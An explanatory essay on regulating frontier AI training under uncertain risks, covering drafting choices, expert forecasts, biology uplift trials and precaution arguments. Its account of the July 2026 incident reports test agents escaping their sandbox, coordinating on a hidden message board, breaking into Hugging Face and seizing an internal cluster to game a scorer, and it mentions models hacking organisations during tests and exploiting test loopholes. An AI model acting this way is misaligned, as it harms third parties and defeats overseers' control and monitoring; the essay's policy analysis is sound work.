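# Regulating the training of unsafe AI systems when the risks are uncertain

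## What does a rule on AI training have to specify?

The regulation of AI training consists of laws and proposed laws that govern how companies build AI models, rather than how people use them. Most law that affects AI concerns its use. For example, a bank that rejects a borrower on a model's advice must follow lending law, no matter who built the model. Since 2023, governments in Europe and the United States have also written rules for the developers of frontier models, the general-purpose models that are among the most capable of their time. Some legislators want those rules to apply during training, before anyone outside the company has used the model. They are concerned about catastrophic risk, which several US texts define as the risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Experts disagree about how likely such harm is, but a statute must still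 be worded precisely.

### How developers make a frontier model

A model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, together with a program that uses them to turn an input, such as a question, into an output. Training sets these numbers. In pretraining, the developer feeds the model text cut into word fragments called tokens. The model predicts the next token, and an algorithm measures the error and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce it. After trillions of tokens, the model can write, translate and program. Engineers do not write these abilities into the model, and the developer learns their extent only by testing.

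A pretrained model continues text but does not reliably follow instructions, so developers fine-tune it on a smaller set of chosen examples, such as good answers to questions. They also apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a person or a program scores the attempts, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. When the tasks involve programming or office work, the model runs commands and operates software on real computers during training. A "training run" here means any computation that sets or changes a model's parameters, from pretraining to the last round of reinforcement learning.

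Developers then test the model. A capability evaluation measures what it can do, for example whether it can help someone build a weapon or break into a computer. Around the same time, staff often begin using the unreleased model for their own work, much of it on software. To release the model, a company may keep the weights on its own servers and sell access, which it can later cut off, or it may publish the weights, which anyone can then copy and no one can recall. In practice, these stages overlap. Developers test partly trained versions, employees use models that are still in training, and companies keep fine-tuning models they released months earlier.

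Legislators who want to measure the size of a training run mostly count FLOP, or floating-point operations. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers, and training compute is the total number of such operations that go into training a model. It measures an amount of work, where a chip's speed is a rate of FLOP per second. For pretraining, engineers use a rough formula:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

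The factor of 6 comes from about two operations per parameter to make each prediction and about four more to work out the correction. Training a model with 500 billion parameters on 30 trillion tokens, with every parameter active on each token, would take about 9 × 10^25 FLOP. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025) gives the threshold in California's frontier AI law as 10^26, so this run would fall just short of it. The run would last about 26 days on 100,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second and working at 40 percent of that speed. The FLOP count does not directly measure what the model has learned.

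### Where the harm can happen

A badly trained model can do damage while its developer is still training or testing it. In July 2026, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with little supervision) that OpenAI was testing got out of their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A law that applies only once a model is released would not have covered them at the time. Representative Erin Houchin cited a breakout from a developer's test environment when she and five colleagues introduced the federal FRONTIER Act that month (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). A month later, one of her co-sponsors was pressing to add language on containment to the bill because of the Hugging Face incident (Kelley, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language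 to FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

Using a model inside the company creates other risks. A model with access to its developer's code and computers could plant flaws in software the company relies on, including the software that trains its successor. An employee could also use an unreleased model for personal ends. Outsiders can see little of what happens at this stage.

After release, the number of people who can misuse the model jumps from a few thousand employees to anyone with an account, or anyone at all if the company has published the weights. Theft of the weights has much the same effect, and the thief can also remove the model's trained refusals by fine-tuning it further. Drafters have begun to cover the whole sequence from development to release. A Senate text in the 2026 *Congressional Record* defines AI security risk to include "development, training, testing, evaluation, deployment, use,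 or release".

Across these points, harm can arise in two ways. In misuse, a person wants the harmful result and the model helps. A model can also act against its developer's intentions and cause harm even if nobody wants the result. Representative Sam Liccardo included both when he described his priorities to Saxena (2026) in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, naming cyberattacks and systems that pursue objectives their operators did not intend. The two call for different precautions. Misuse requires a person with access, so a developer can reduce it by screening users and guarding the weights. Neither measure restrains a model that misbehaves inside the company's test environment. The categories in legal drafts do not always match this division, since a cyberattack can be either kind, and no human attacker directed the one on Hugging Face.

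### Five blanks in one sentence

Any rule on training has to settle which training runs it covers, which developers it binds, at what stage it applies, what duty it imposes, and what evidence decides whether a developer has complied. Here is an invented statute that fills all five in a single sentence, badly:

> No large developer shall train a dangerous AI model until it has shown that the model is safe.

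A rule on dangerous training runs has to specify which runs it covers before anyone has seen the finished model. Drafters could list those runs if scientists knew which abilities lead to disaster and which runs produce those abilities. Without that knowledge, drafters use a proxy, a measurable feature that stands in for the danger. The usual proxy is training compute, and the duty applies above a set threshold. Any proxy will be over-inclusive, catching harmless runs, or under-inclusive, missing harmful ones, or both, and how badly it errs in either direction depends on the facts in dispute. A compute threshold also becomes outdated, because algorithms grow more efficient and a given capability takes less compute each year. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a Senate proposal that lets the energy secretary propose a new definition,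 which takes effect only once Congress approves it.

Limiting a rule to "large" developers rests on a guess about where danger will come from. Sponsors of the federal FRONTIER Act defend its narrow scope. Representative Scott Franklin said that it covers "only the handful of companies" that build the most powerful models, and that it ties coverage to spending on AI research and development. Rules triggered by features of the company instead of the model are called entity-based regulation. California's legislature also chose a narrow scope, but it conceded in the statute's findings that smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and that more legislation may then be necessary (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). The findings give no date for this, and nobody knows enough to set one.

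The word "train" in the invented statute means that the developer must provide proof before training starts, when there is no model to test. If the drafter moves the duty to release, the developer will have a model to test, but the law won't cover an accident in the laboratory before then. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes two proposals from late 2026 that set different checkpoints. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before release, while the draft SAFE AI Act would put government testers inside the companies to examine models before internal as well as external use. Someone who worries mainly about misuse can accept a check before release, but someone who worries about models escaping control will want one before internal use or even earlier.

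A rule that developers "shall not train until" they meet some condition is a conditional ban. Milder rules would require them to publish a safety plan, report accidents or hire an auditor. How strict the rule should be depends on how large the danger is, and disclosure duties can reduce uncertainty about that. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on California's law, describes the statute in these terms: companies design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence behind them, government bodies check the claims, and lawmakers can use what is learned to write later laws. This is a sensible approach for a first law if serious harm is some years off, but it helps much less if the harm comes before the evidence.

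"Shown that the model is safe" is the hardest part to specify. A test can reveal that a model has a dangerous ability, but when a test reveals nothing, the ability may be absent or the testers may have failed to draw it out. The invented statute puts the burden of proof on the developer, who might never be able to meet it. A draft federal bill from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, puts the burden on the government instead. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the government could stop a model only if it showed that catastrophic harm (more than 50 people dead or badly hurt, or losses above $1 billion) was both foreseeable and imminent, and a federal judge ordered the suspension. When the risks are very uncertain, whoever has to prove the case will often lose, so the choice of who bears the burden can decide more cases than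 the safety standard does.

### Risk, deep uncertainty and two ways to be wrong

The economist Frank Knight, in *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), distinguished risk, where the odds can be measured, from uncertainty, where they cannot. A fire insurer faces risk because it can use records of many thousands of houses to estimate how many are likely to burn next year. Current writers use the term "deep uncertainty" for cases where experts cannot agree on the probabilities, or on the model that would produce them. The danger from frontier training fits that description.

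Much modern regulation assumes that regulators can calculate risks as insurers do. In *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance*, Fry (2025) lists five tasks for any risk-based regulator, drawn from the legal scholars Julia Black and Robert Baldwin: define who or what is at risk, decide how much risk is tolerable, assess the risk, sort it into categories, and tie the categories to regulatory institutions and resources. European meat inspectors can do all this because they test for *Salmonella* and *E. coli*, whose effects on people have long been known. The European Union's AI Act follows a similar pattern. It bans some uses of AI, places strict requirements on "high-risk" uses such as hiring and policing, and leaves minimal-risk systems alone, though it covers general-purpose models in a separate chapter. Fry, like Black, objects that for certain AI technologies neither the probability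 nor the impact of a bad outcome can be calculated. If so, regulators can't complete the risk assessment and have little basis for sorting those technologies into categories.

Many decision theorists reject Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty. Following Leonard Savage, they hold that a rational person can always assign a personal probability to an event and act on it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at one in four, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). But there is no record of AI catastrophes to check such an estimate against, the way an insurer can check its odds against last year's fires. Amodei's figure also doesn't apply to any particular training run, which is what a regulator would have to judge.

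Such a regulator can make two errors: restricting training that is safe, and permitting training that is dangerous. Let *p* be the probability that a given run is dangerous, *C* the benefit that society loses if the regulator restricts a safe run, and *L* the damage if the regulator permits a dangerous one. Assume for simplicity that a restriction prevents the damage completely. Restricting then costs (1 − *p*) × *C* on average, permitting costs *p* × *L*, and restriction is the cheaper choice when

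*p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*)

If *C* is $1 billion and *L* is $100 billion, the threshold for *p* is just below 1 percent. Two experts who agree about every cost will still give opposite advice if one puts *p* at 3 percent and the other at 0.1 percent. The formula would settle their dispute if the odds were known, but under deep uncertainty it mostly shows where they disagree. *C* and *L* can also be disputed.

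A stricter rule allows fewer unsafe systems to be trained but blocks more safe ones. Better tests are one of the few ways to reduce both errors. The victims of a disaster are visible, but nobody can identify the patients who would have benefited from a drug that a blocked model might have helped to find. A government can lift a restriction later, but it cannot recall published model weights. Singer and colleagues describe this as an evidence dilemma, in which acting early may entrench ineffective policies and waiting may leave society exposed to serious risks.

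### The laws and bills

As of December 2026, Congress has passed no law on frontier models, but some states have. The heads of six large technology companies signed an accord with President Trump in September, but the accord is voluntary, according to AP. California's governor vetoed SB 1047 in 2024 and signed a milder successor, SB 53, on September 29, 2025. SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, according to DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025). New York and Illinois have since enacted frontier laws, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with California's.

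LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that the federal bill raised most often in this debate is pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. The original text would preempt (override) state rules on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. On November 19 its Democratic author, Lori Trahan, published an outline of a revision that would preserve state laws that are more protective, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, has not formally joined the new version, Hashim and colleagues report. If the bill does not pass before the present Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and the sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Anthropic's proposed bill is at an earlier stage, and Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) described it in November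 as an early, private draft.

| Name | Jurisdiction | Date | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act | European Union | June 13, 2024 (adoption) | In force since August 1, 2024; duties apply in stages |
| Executive Order 14110 | United States | October 30, 2023 (signature) | President Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025 |
| SB 1047 | California | August 2024 (passage) | Governor Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024 |
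| SB 53, Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act | California | September 29, 2025 (signature) | In force since January 1, 2026 |
| RAISE Act | New York | December 2025 (signature) | Law; takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| SB 315 | Illinois | 2026 | Law |
| FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 | United States | July 23, 2026 (introduction) | Bill in House committee; revision under way |
| Anthropic's draft federal bill | United States | October 16, 2026 (first press report) | Private draft at last report, in November |

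## How strong is the evidence that training frontier models is dangerous?

A regulator deciding whether to restrict a training run needs some idea of how likely the run is to end in disaster. No AI catastrophe has happened yet, so the evidence is indirect. It consists of experts' estimates of the probability of disaster, experiments and evaluations that measure what models can do, and incidents in which models did things their developers had not authorised. The estimates concern the outcome that matters most, but nobody can check them. Other researchers can repeat an experiment, but it covers only particular models in a particular setting. Incidents happen under real conditions, though much of what the public knows about them comes from the company responsible.

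### What experts estimate

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer questions anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. The study recruited 272 experts from 37 countries, and 214 of them completed all three rounds, held between September and November 2025. It covered 24 risks, from discrimination to weapons, and each expert rated only those in their own field. For each risk, the expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the five years to September 2030. Experts did this once assuming "business as usual", in which governments and companies add no new precautions against AI risks, and once assuming "pragmatic", cost-effective precautions.

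Under business as usual, the panel gave its highest average probability of catastrophe, 21.5 percent, to "dangerous capabilities", and its second highest, 21.0 percent, to the deliberate use of AI in weapons and cyberattacks. Dangerous capabilities include deception, cyberattack and weapons design, whether a person misuses the ability or the model itself goes wrong. Eighteen of the 24 risks reached at least 10 percent. With pragmatic precautions, the two highest figures both fell to 12 percent, and the figure for misalignment, in which AI systems pursue goals people did not intend, fell by 8 points to 9 percent, but every risk remained at 5 percent or more.

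These numbers are easy to misread because "catastrophic" covered several kinds of harm: more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or an intangible harm such as the collapse of democracy around the world. An expert who feared a very expensive wave of fraud could give the same answer as one who feared an engineered plague. Saeri and colleagues first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, but raised it when pilot testing showed that some of the risks already cost more than that each year. An accident that killed 60 people would be only "substantial" in the study, but catastrophic under several US legal texts.

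Saeri and colleagues warn against combining the 18 risks into one probability, because they did not ask for a joint probability and the catastrophes are probably correlated. If the risks were independent and each had a 10 percent chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be about 85 percent.

The way the experts were recruited may also have raised the figures. The researchers could track responses for 826 people they invited by email or through colleagues, and only 163 of them took part. Other participants volunteered. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may worry about it more than their peers, and that specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than trained forecasters do. The experts were also judging the effects of AI across the whole economy, not the likelihood that a single training run would cause a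 catastrophe.

In late 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament compared the forecasts of AI experts with those of "superforecasters", people with training and skill in predicting events such as elections and wars. Both groups estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100.

| Group | 25th percentile | Median | 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
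| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | Close to 0 | 0.38% | 1% |

The estimates of a fairly worried AI expert and a fairly relaxed superforecaster therefore differed by a factor of at least 100. The participants had spent months trying to persuade one another and were offered money for succeeding, but the organisers reported that few changed their minds.

### Whether such numbers can guide policy

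In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor cited the tournament as a reason for governments to ignore all such estimates. A forecaster can justify a probability by counting similar past events, but no past event resembles human extinction by AI. A forecaster can also calculate a probability from a tested theory. Scientists can estimate the chance of a catastrophic asteroid strike because they have observed thousands of small impacts and can model how frequency changes with size. Nobody has a comparable theory of how AI will develop or how governments will respond to it. Forecasters therefore have to rely on their own judgement, which varies enormously between them.

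One might hope to rely on forecasters with good track records. Narayanan and Kapoor show why this fails for rare events. Suppose two forecasters know the true probability of everything they predict, but one of them never gives a figure below 1 percent. She will overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. Yet the two disagree on only about one forecast in a hundred, and the disagreement hardly affects their scores. Write ε for the 1 percent floor. Under the logarithmic scoring rule, a standard way to grade forecasts, the gap between their average scores is roughly ε², or one part in 10,000. Random variation in the average shrinks only with the square root of the number of forecasts, *N*, so the gap becomes visible when

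*N* ≈ 1/ε⁴ = 100 million forecasts

With the Brier score, another common scoring rule, it takes about a trillion, so a forecaster could exaggerate every small risk for a lifetime and still have an excellent record.

Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that forecasters exaggerate the danger, because people who expect AI to transform the world are more likely to work on it, and people who fear it are more likely to take up forecasting. They leave aside reasons why forecasters might underestimate the danger, because they think whoever wants to restrict people's freedom must justify the estimate.

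The law professor Matthew Tokson (2024), in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, replied on the website Lawfare that governments already regulate climate change, pandemics and genetic modification without exact odds. Whether they should do the same for AI is a separate question from whether the odds mean anything, and on this Tokson has a more direct answer. He breaks extinction into stages that do have precedents:

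*P*(extinction) = *P*(very capable AI) × *P*(misaligned, given that) × *P*(extinction, given both)

For the first stage, a forecaster can look at games and other narrow fields where computers already outperform people. Evidence of misalignment includes systems that found unwanted shortcuts, such as one that learned to "sort" data quickly by deleting it. For the last stage, Tokson points to the many species that died out when humans or invasive animals arrived.

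This makes an estimate easier to argue about, but not much more precise. If reasonable people can place each factor anywhere between 10 and 50 percent, the product can be anything from 0.1 to 12.5 percent, a range about as wide as the tournament's. Tokson grants that none of his precedents is the same as the event in question, and Narayanan and Kapoor had already considered animal extinctions and concluded that they are no evidence about whether people will lose control of AI. Tokson also cites a survey in which, he says, most AI experts gave at least a 10 percent chance to extinction or something equivalent. Fewer than half of the AI experts in the tournament gave a probability that high, though they were answering a narrower question with a deadline.

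Narayanan and Kapoor have the better argument about precision. A regulator should not put any of these figures into a cost-benefit formula as though it were as reliable as an insurer's estimate. But an unreliable estimate may be too low as well as too high. Narayanan and Kapoor also claim that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, and a reader objected in a comment on the essay that their own argument rules out such confidence. Their case against relying on the estimates is strongest for extinction and weaker for the smaller disasters that the laws address. Cyberattacks have caused billions in losses before, and Saeri and colleagues name cybercrime as an area where past events can provide a partial basis for an estimate.

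### Experiments on biological misuse

Researchers can test parts of the danger without forecasting all of it. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) tested whether AI helps beginners do the kind of laboratory work needed to produce a virus. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to two groups. One group had the internet with AI tools blocked, and the other had the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. Both groups worked on the tasks without guidance in a fully equipped laboratory for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

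Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). A difference of one person could easily be due to chance. But the trial was too small to rule out a real benefit, because far fewer people succeeded than the researchers had expected. They had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. They calculate that, at the rates they saw, a trial of this size had about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

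Other measures leaned towards a benefit. In growing cells, one of the core tasks, 68.8 percent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps, a larger share of the AI group reached the step. In an unplanned analysis that pooled the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The models of mid-2025 therefore did not make beginners competent in virology over a summer, but they may have helped somewhat.

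This result may not hold for later models. On one task, the models often gave wrong genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials, errors that a better model might not make. Participants also struggled to get useful answers. Those who used the models more did no better at growing cells, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Hong and colleagues caution against using the trial to estimate worst-case risk. But the trial may also have made the work look too easy, since participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the steps into a complete project. A trial with beginners also cannot show how much AI would help a trained biologist.

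The effect was much larger on tasks done entirely at a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, compared novices with and without AI on eight sets of biology tasks relevant to security, and report that those with AI were 4.16 times more accurate. The models often did better alone than when novices used them, so the novices were not getting all the help the models could give. Together, the two studies suggest that AI helped beginners less in the laboratory because they lacked manual skill and used the models poorly. Better models and more practised users could partly fix the poor use, but would do less about the lack of manual skill.

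### The break-ins of July 2026

Hacking requires no manual skill, so a test of a model's hacking ability comes closer to a real attack. In July 2026, one of these tests became a real attack. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the trouble began in May and June, while the company was training several research models with reinforcement learning. It did not plan to release these models. In many of the training tasks, it had given the agents no internet access and no way to contact one another. Some agents obtained both, and they used an internal software service as a message board. A team at OpenAI noticed some of this in late May. When the service failed under heavy agent traffic on July 4, the managers handling the failure did not know about the message board. They had the service rebuilt, which erased the board, and the company resumed its evaluations.

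By July 8, agents in a hacking evaluation had set up a new message board. Two staff members of METR, which tests AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, later examined the records at OpenAI's offices. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. The agents ran commands on dozens of the company's servers, obtained a limited amount of private data and gained credentials for its messaging platform. They then turned back to OpenAI's own network and took administrator control of a research cluster. OpenAI's monitoring flagged the activity on July 19, three days after Hugging Face publicly reported an intrusion.

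The agents were trying to pass a test, not to do damage. Fortune (2026) describes them as looking for the answers, and quotes Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who worked on its technical report, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it into passing them. Many of the tasks were impossible by the permitted method, and 93 percent of those discussed on the board came from a set that no OpenAI model had ever solved. The attack could not have raised the agents' scores, because OpenAI's scorer did not make the check they were trying to defeat.

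The agents' lack of malice is only partly reassuring. Their instructions limited them to one method of solving each task, and their written reasoning shows they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. More than 90 percent of the 533 agents on the board at the height of the attack joined it anyway. A few refused, and some tried to stop others from moving private data.

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched the records of its own cybersecurity evaluations and found that its models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026) reports that the search covered more than 141,000 test runs, which is about one incident per 47,000 runs. Such rates are rare in this debate, but this one would be hard to apply to other models because it depends on how Anthropic set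 up its tests and what the search could detect.

### From unauthorised access to catastrophe

When Narayanan and Kapoor argued with Tokson's side in 2024, the examples of misaligned AI were mostly chatbots that insulted their users and programs that found shortcuts. Two years later, it is established that AI agents can break into another company's systems against their instructions, that hundreds of them can cooperate to do it, and that their developer can fail to notice for more than a week. This bears on the chance of misalignment, the middle term of Tokson's calculation, although these agents were far less capable than the superhuman AI he had in mind.

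The claim that agents could cause a catastrophe is still an inference from this evidence. To kill more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, agents would have to reach something like a hospital network or a power grid, disrupt it, and keep going until people could no longer prevent the harm. The July attack lost force within days, partly because many of the agents, including those coordinating it, had reached the end of their runs. But agents can cause damage without trying to, as the failure of OpenAI's software service on July 4 showed. OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot", and one of the outside investigators wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that it might be the last one. Wijk and colleagues did not investigate whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

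It is also disputed how much training was to blame, and OpenAI's own account supports both sides. The company reviewed a training run that had contributed to the main model behind the attack. As the run went on, agents more often searched for hidden files, probed system settings and sent one another unauthorised messages. The training also reinforced some of this cheating, which may have made the model more likely to use similar methods in July. But OpenAI also reports that the model's tendency to compromise computer systems in the same evaluation can fall more than a hundredfold when it runs with the instructions and software of the public ChatGPT product. The company was also not monitoring the agents' reasoning in these tests, and it estimates that its current monitoring would have raised an alarm more than a day before the break-in. A law has to cover what developers train if training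 is the main cause, but rules on how they test and run their models might be enough if the main cause is missing safeguards.

The outside investigation could not settle this. Its agreement with OpenAI did not cover how the behaviour arose in training or how well the safeguards worked. The investigators took no payment and say they noted anything OpenAI removed that was important to their conclusions. But they had only six days on site and relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the records, even though about 5 percent of the attackers were agents running that model. A fuller inquiry would need much more access. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators to be able to run the models themselves, search the training data for similar incidents, and retrain models with parts of the data removed to see whether the behaviour disappears. Such experiments could show how often a given kind of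 training produces a given kind of misbehaviour.

Nobody can yet measure the probability of a catastrophe from frontier AI. When regulators assess a new drug, they know what liver damage looks like and can count the cases. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) argue that analysts of frontier AI cannot even list the events whose probabilities they would estimate, because many possible disasters have never happened and nobody has thought of them. They propose that one group write detailed accounts of imagined catastrophes while insurance underwriters separately estimate the probability and cost of each. The US government already does part of this for terrorism. In 2024 it asked insurers to estimate their losses from a fictional car bomb that spreads radioactive material over Atlanta. Carpenter and colleagues expect the method to correct complacency about dangers that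 nobody has considered and to reduce alarm about stories that look implausible once someone has to spell them out. The underwriters' probabilities would still be judgements, so Narayanan and Kapoor's objection would apply to them, but each would refer to a stated chain of events that others could examine and dispute.

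## Should a government act before the evidence is settled?

Governments have to decide what to do about frontier training while the probability of a catastrophe is still unknown. They risk acting too early or waiting too long. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that this evidence dilemma arises because AI systems are gaining abilities quickly, while evidence about the risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated experts to advise on the report, which recommends no particular policy.

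Waiting does not guarantee up-to-date evidence. By the time Hong and colleagues published their biology trial, developers had better models than the ones it had tested. Tests may not improve with time either. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often recognise when they are being tested and exploit loopholes in the tests, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed before release. Some companies faced a smaller version of this dilemma in 2025, when their tests could not rule out that new models would help novices develop biological weapons. They released the models with extra safeguards. A company can drop an unnecessary safeguard the following month, whereas a legislature may need years to repeal a law.

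### Waiting, and the fear of locking in the wrong rule

Dean Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, has made the best-known case for holding back. He has since joined OpenAI to build a policy team, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, so he now has an interest in the outcome. Although he argues for restraint, he takes the threat of AI-assisted bioweapons seriously, and in September 2025 he told the podcast host Robert Wiblin that he saw an 80 to 90 percent chance of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, within 20 years.

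Ball objects that regulation creates path dependency. Once companies, officials and lawyers have organised themselves around a rule, they resist replacing it, even if it was aimed at the wrong danger or gave power to the wrong institution. If a law treated runaway AI as the main threat and made developers answer for every copy of a model, few companies would publish their models' weights. If the main threat then turned out to be a handful of companies with overwhelming power, the law would have suppressed the freely available models that might have kept them in check. Ball thinks nobody yet knows enough about the economics of AI to tell whether open models are a good thing, and he fears that by guessing "we'll lock ourselves into some suboptimal dynamic".

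Legislators have guessed wrong before about how a technology would develop. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) give the example of the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992. Congress was trying to get ahead of home taping, but the personal computer soon made the law mostly obsolete. They also point out that SB 1047, a vetoed California bill, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months of the veto, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model built on a base model whose final training run had apparently cost less than $6 million.

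Opponents of new rules can also point out that product liability, contract, privacy and intellectual property law already apply to AI companies. An article in the National Law Review argues that governments should establish how far these laws can be applied to AI before adding new ones. An essay in Lawfare goes further, arguing that premature regulation does more damage than continued study.

One problem with this position is that inaction also creates path dependency. Companies that grow up without rules acquire customers, investors and political influence, and Ball himself worries about an AI company worth $50 trillion. A 2025 budget bill in Congress would have locked in inaction by banning state AI regulation for ten years, but the Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. Winter and Bullock note that only 27 bills became law in 2023, so Congress would probably have taken a long time to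 reverse the ban or replace it with a federal law.

Existing law also applies mostly after the damage is done. The threat of a lawsuit deters a company from causing harms it could pay for, but deters it less when the damages would exceed everything it owns. And a company can create a serious danger without breaking any law. By April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown software vulnerabilities, and Winter and Bullock think that releasing such a model to the public without warning would probably have been legal.

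A commentary from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) grants that Ball and other critics of the state bills often make fair complaints about particular clauses, but argues that a flawed law may still be better than none. Ball's record suggests that he partly agrees. He opposed SB 1047 in 2024, then supported SB 53 a year later after new "reasoning" models impressed him. According to SmarterX's summary of a later essay, he proposed a federal duty to publish safety frameworks, with government-certified private auditors. His argument therefore counts against licences and detailed technical requirements, which are expensive to get wrong, but much less against a rule that costs little and would be easy to abandon.

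### Precaution, weak and strong

People who want strict rules now often appeal to the precautionary principle, but they do not all mean the same thing by it. The 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment states a weak version, in which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. It leaves open what those measures should be. The European Union weighs the disadvantages of regulating against those of not regulating, and Winter and Bullock note that its code of practice for general-purpose models invokes the principle in that form. Ball could accept this form with little change to his views.

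The strong version forbids an activity until whoever proposes it has proved it safe. Drug companies face a similar rule, since they must show that a medicine is safe and effective before they sell it. Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns for an equivalent rule in AI, argued for a ban on developing superintelligence in a debate with Ball in The Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence*. The case for the strong version is that blocking a safe training run only delays the benefits, but permitting a catastrophic one may leave no chance to correct the mistake. It also seems fair to make developers pay for the proof, since they know most about their models and collect the profits.

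The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in *Laws of Fear* (2005), objected that the strong precautionary principle, which bars any step that might cause serious harm, forbids everything, including the regulation it is supposed to justify. A regulator who keeps a drug off the market until its safety is certain lets some patients die in the meantime. A country that rejects nuclear power may burn more coal, and Winter and Bullock estimate that air pollution nuclear power could have prevented has probably killed hundreds of thousands of people. The principle would also forbid a government from blocking AI research, because doing so might delay a vaccine. Sunstein thought people miss this because they notice the vivid risks of a new technology and overlook the risks of going without it.

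He made an exception for catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate. In such cases he thought it can be reasonable to compare the worst outcome of each option and choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad, a rule called maximin. Applied to frontier training in its simplest form, it looks like this:

| | Training is in fact safe | Training is in fact dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Permit | Benefits arrive early | Catastrophe |
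| Restrict | Benefits arrive late | Benefits arrive late, no catastrophe |

The maximin rule, which selects the option with the least bad worst outcome, favours restriction because the worst result of restricting is a delay. People can apply the rule without first agreeing on the probability of a disaster. Sunstein did not mean that it justifies any sacrifice, because a society that guarded against every imaginable disaster would have no resources left for anything else.

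The argument depends heavily on the assumption that regulation could not itself lead to catastrophe. Winter and Bullock give two reasons why it could. Authoritarian states might continue the research that democracies had stopped, and the blocked AI might have prevented a pandemic or a nuclear war. If either is possible, both options could end in disaster and maximin no longer chooses between them. The claim about foreign research is more useful because governments can investigate how far behind those developers are and whether they would stop too. The possibility that AI would have prevented a pandemic is about as speculative as the AI catastrophes it is weighed against.

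Sunstein's exception is therefore a good argument for precautions that are inexpensive or brief, because a short delay is unlikely to cause its own disaster. A ban that lasts until developers prove their systems safe is neither inexpensive nor brief. No developer can supply that proof today, so the ban would amount to a moratorium of unknown length, which would give both of Winter and Bullock's scenarios more time to happen.

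### Rules that produce evidence

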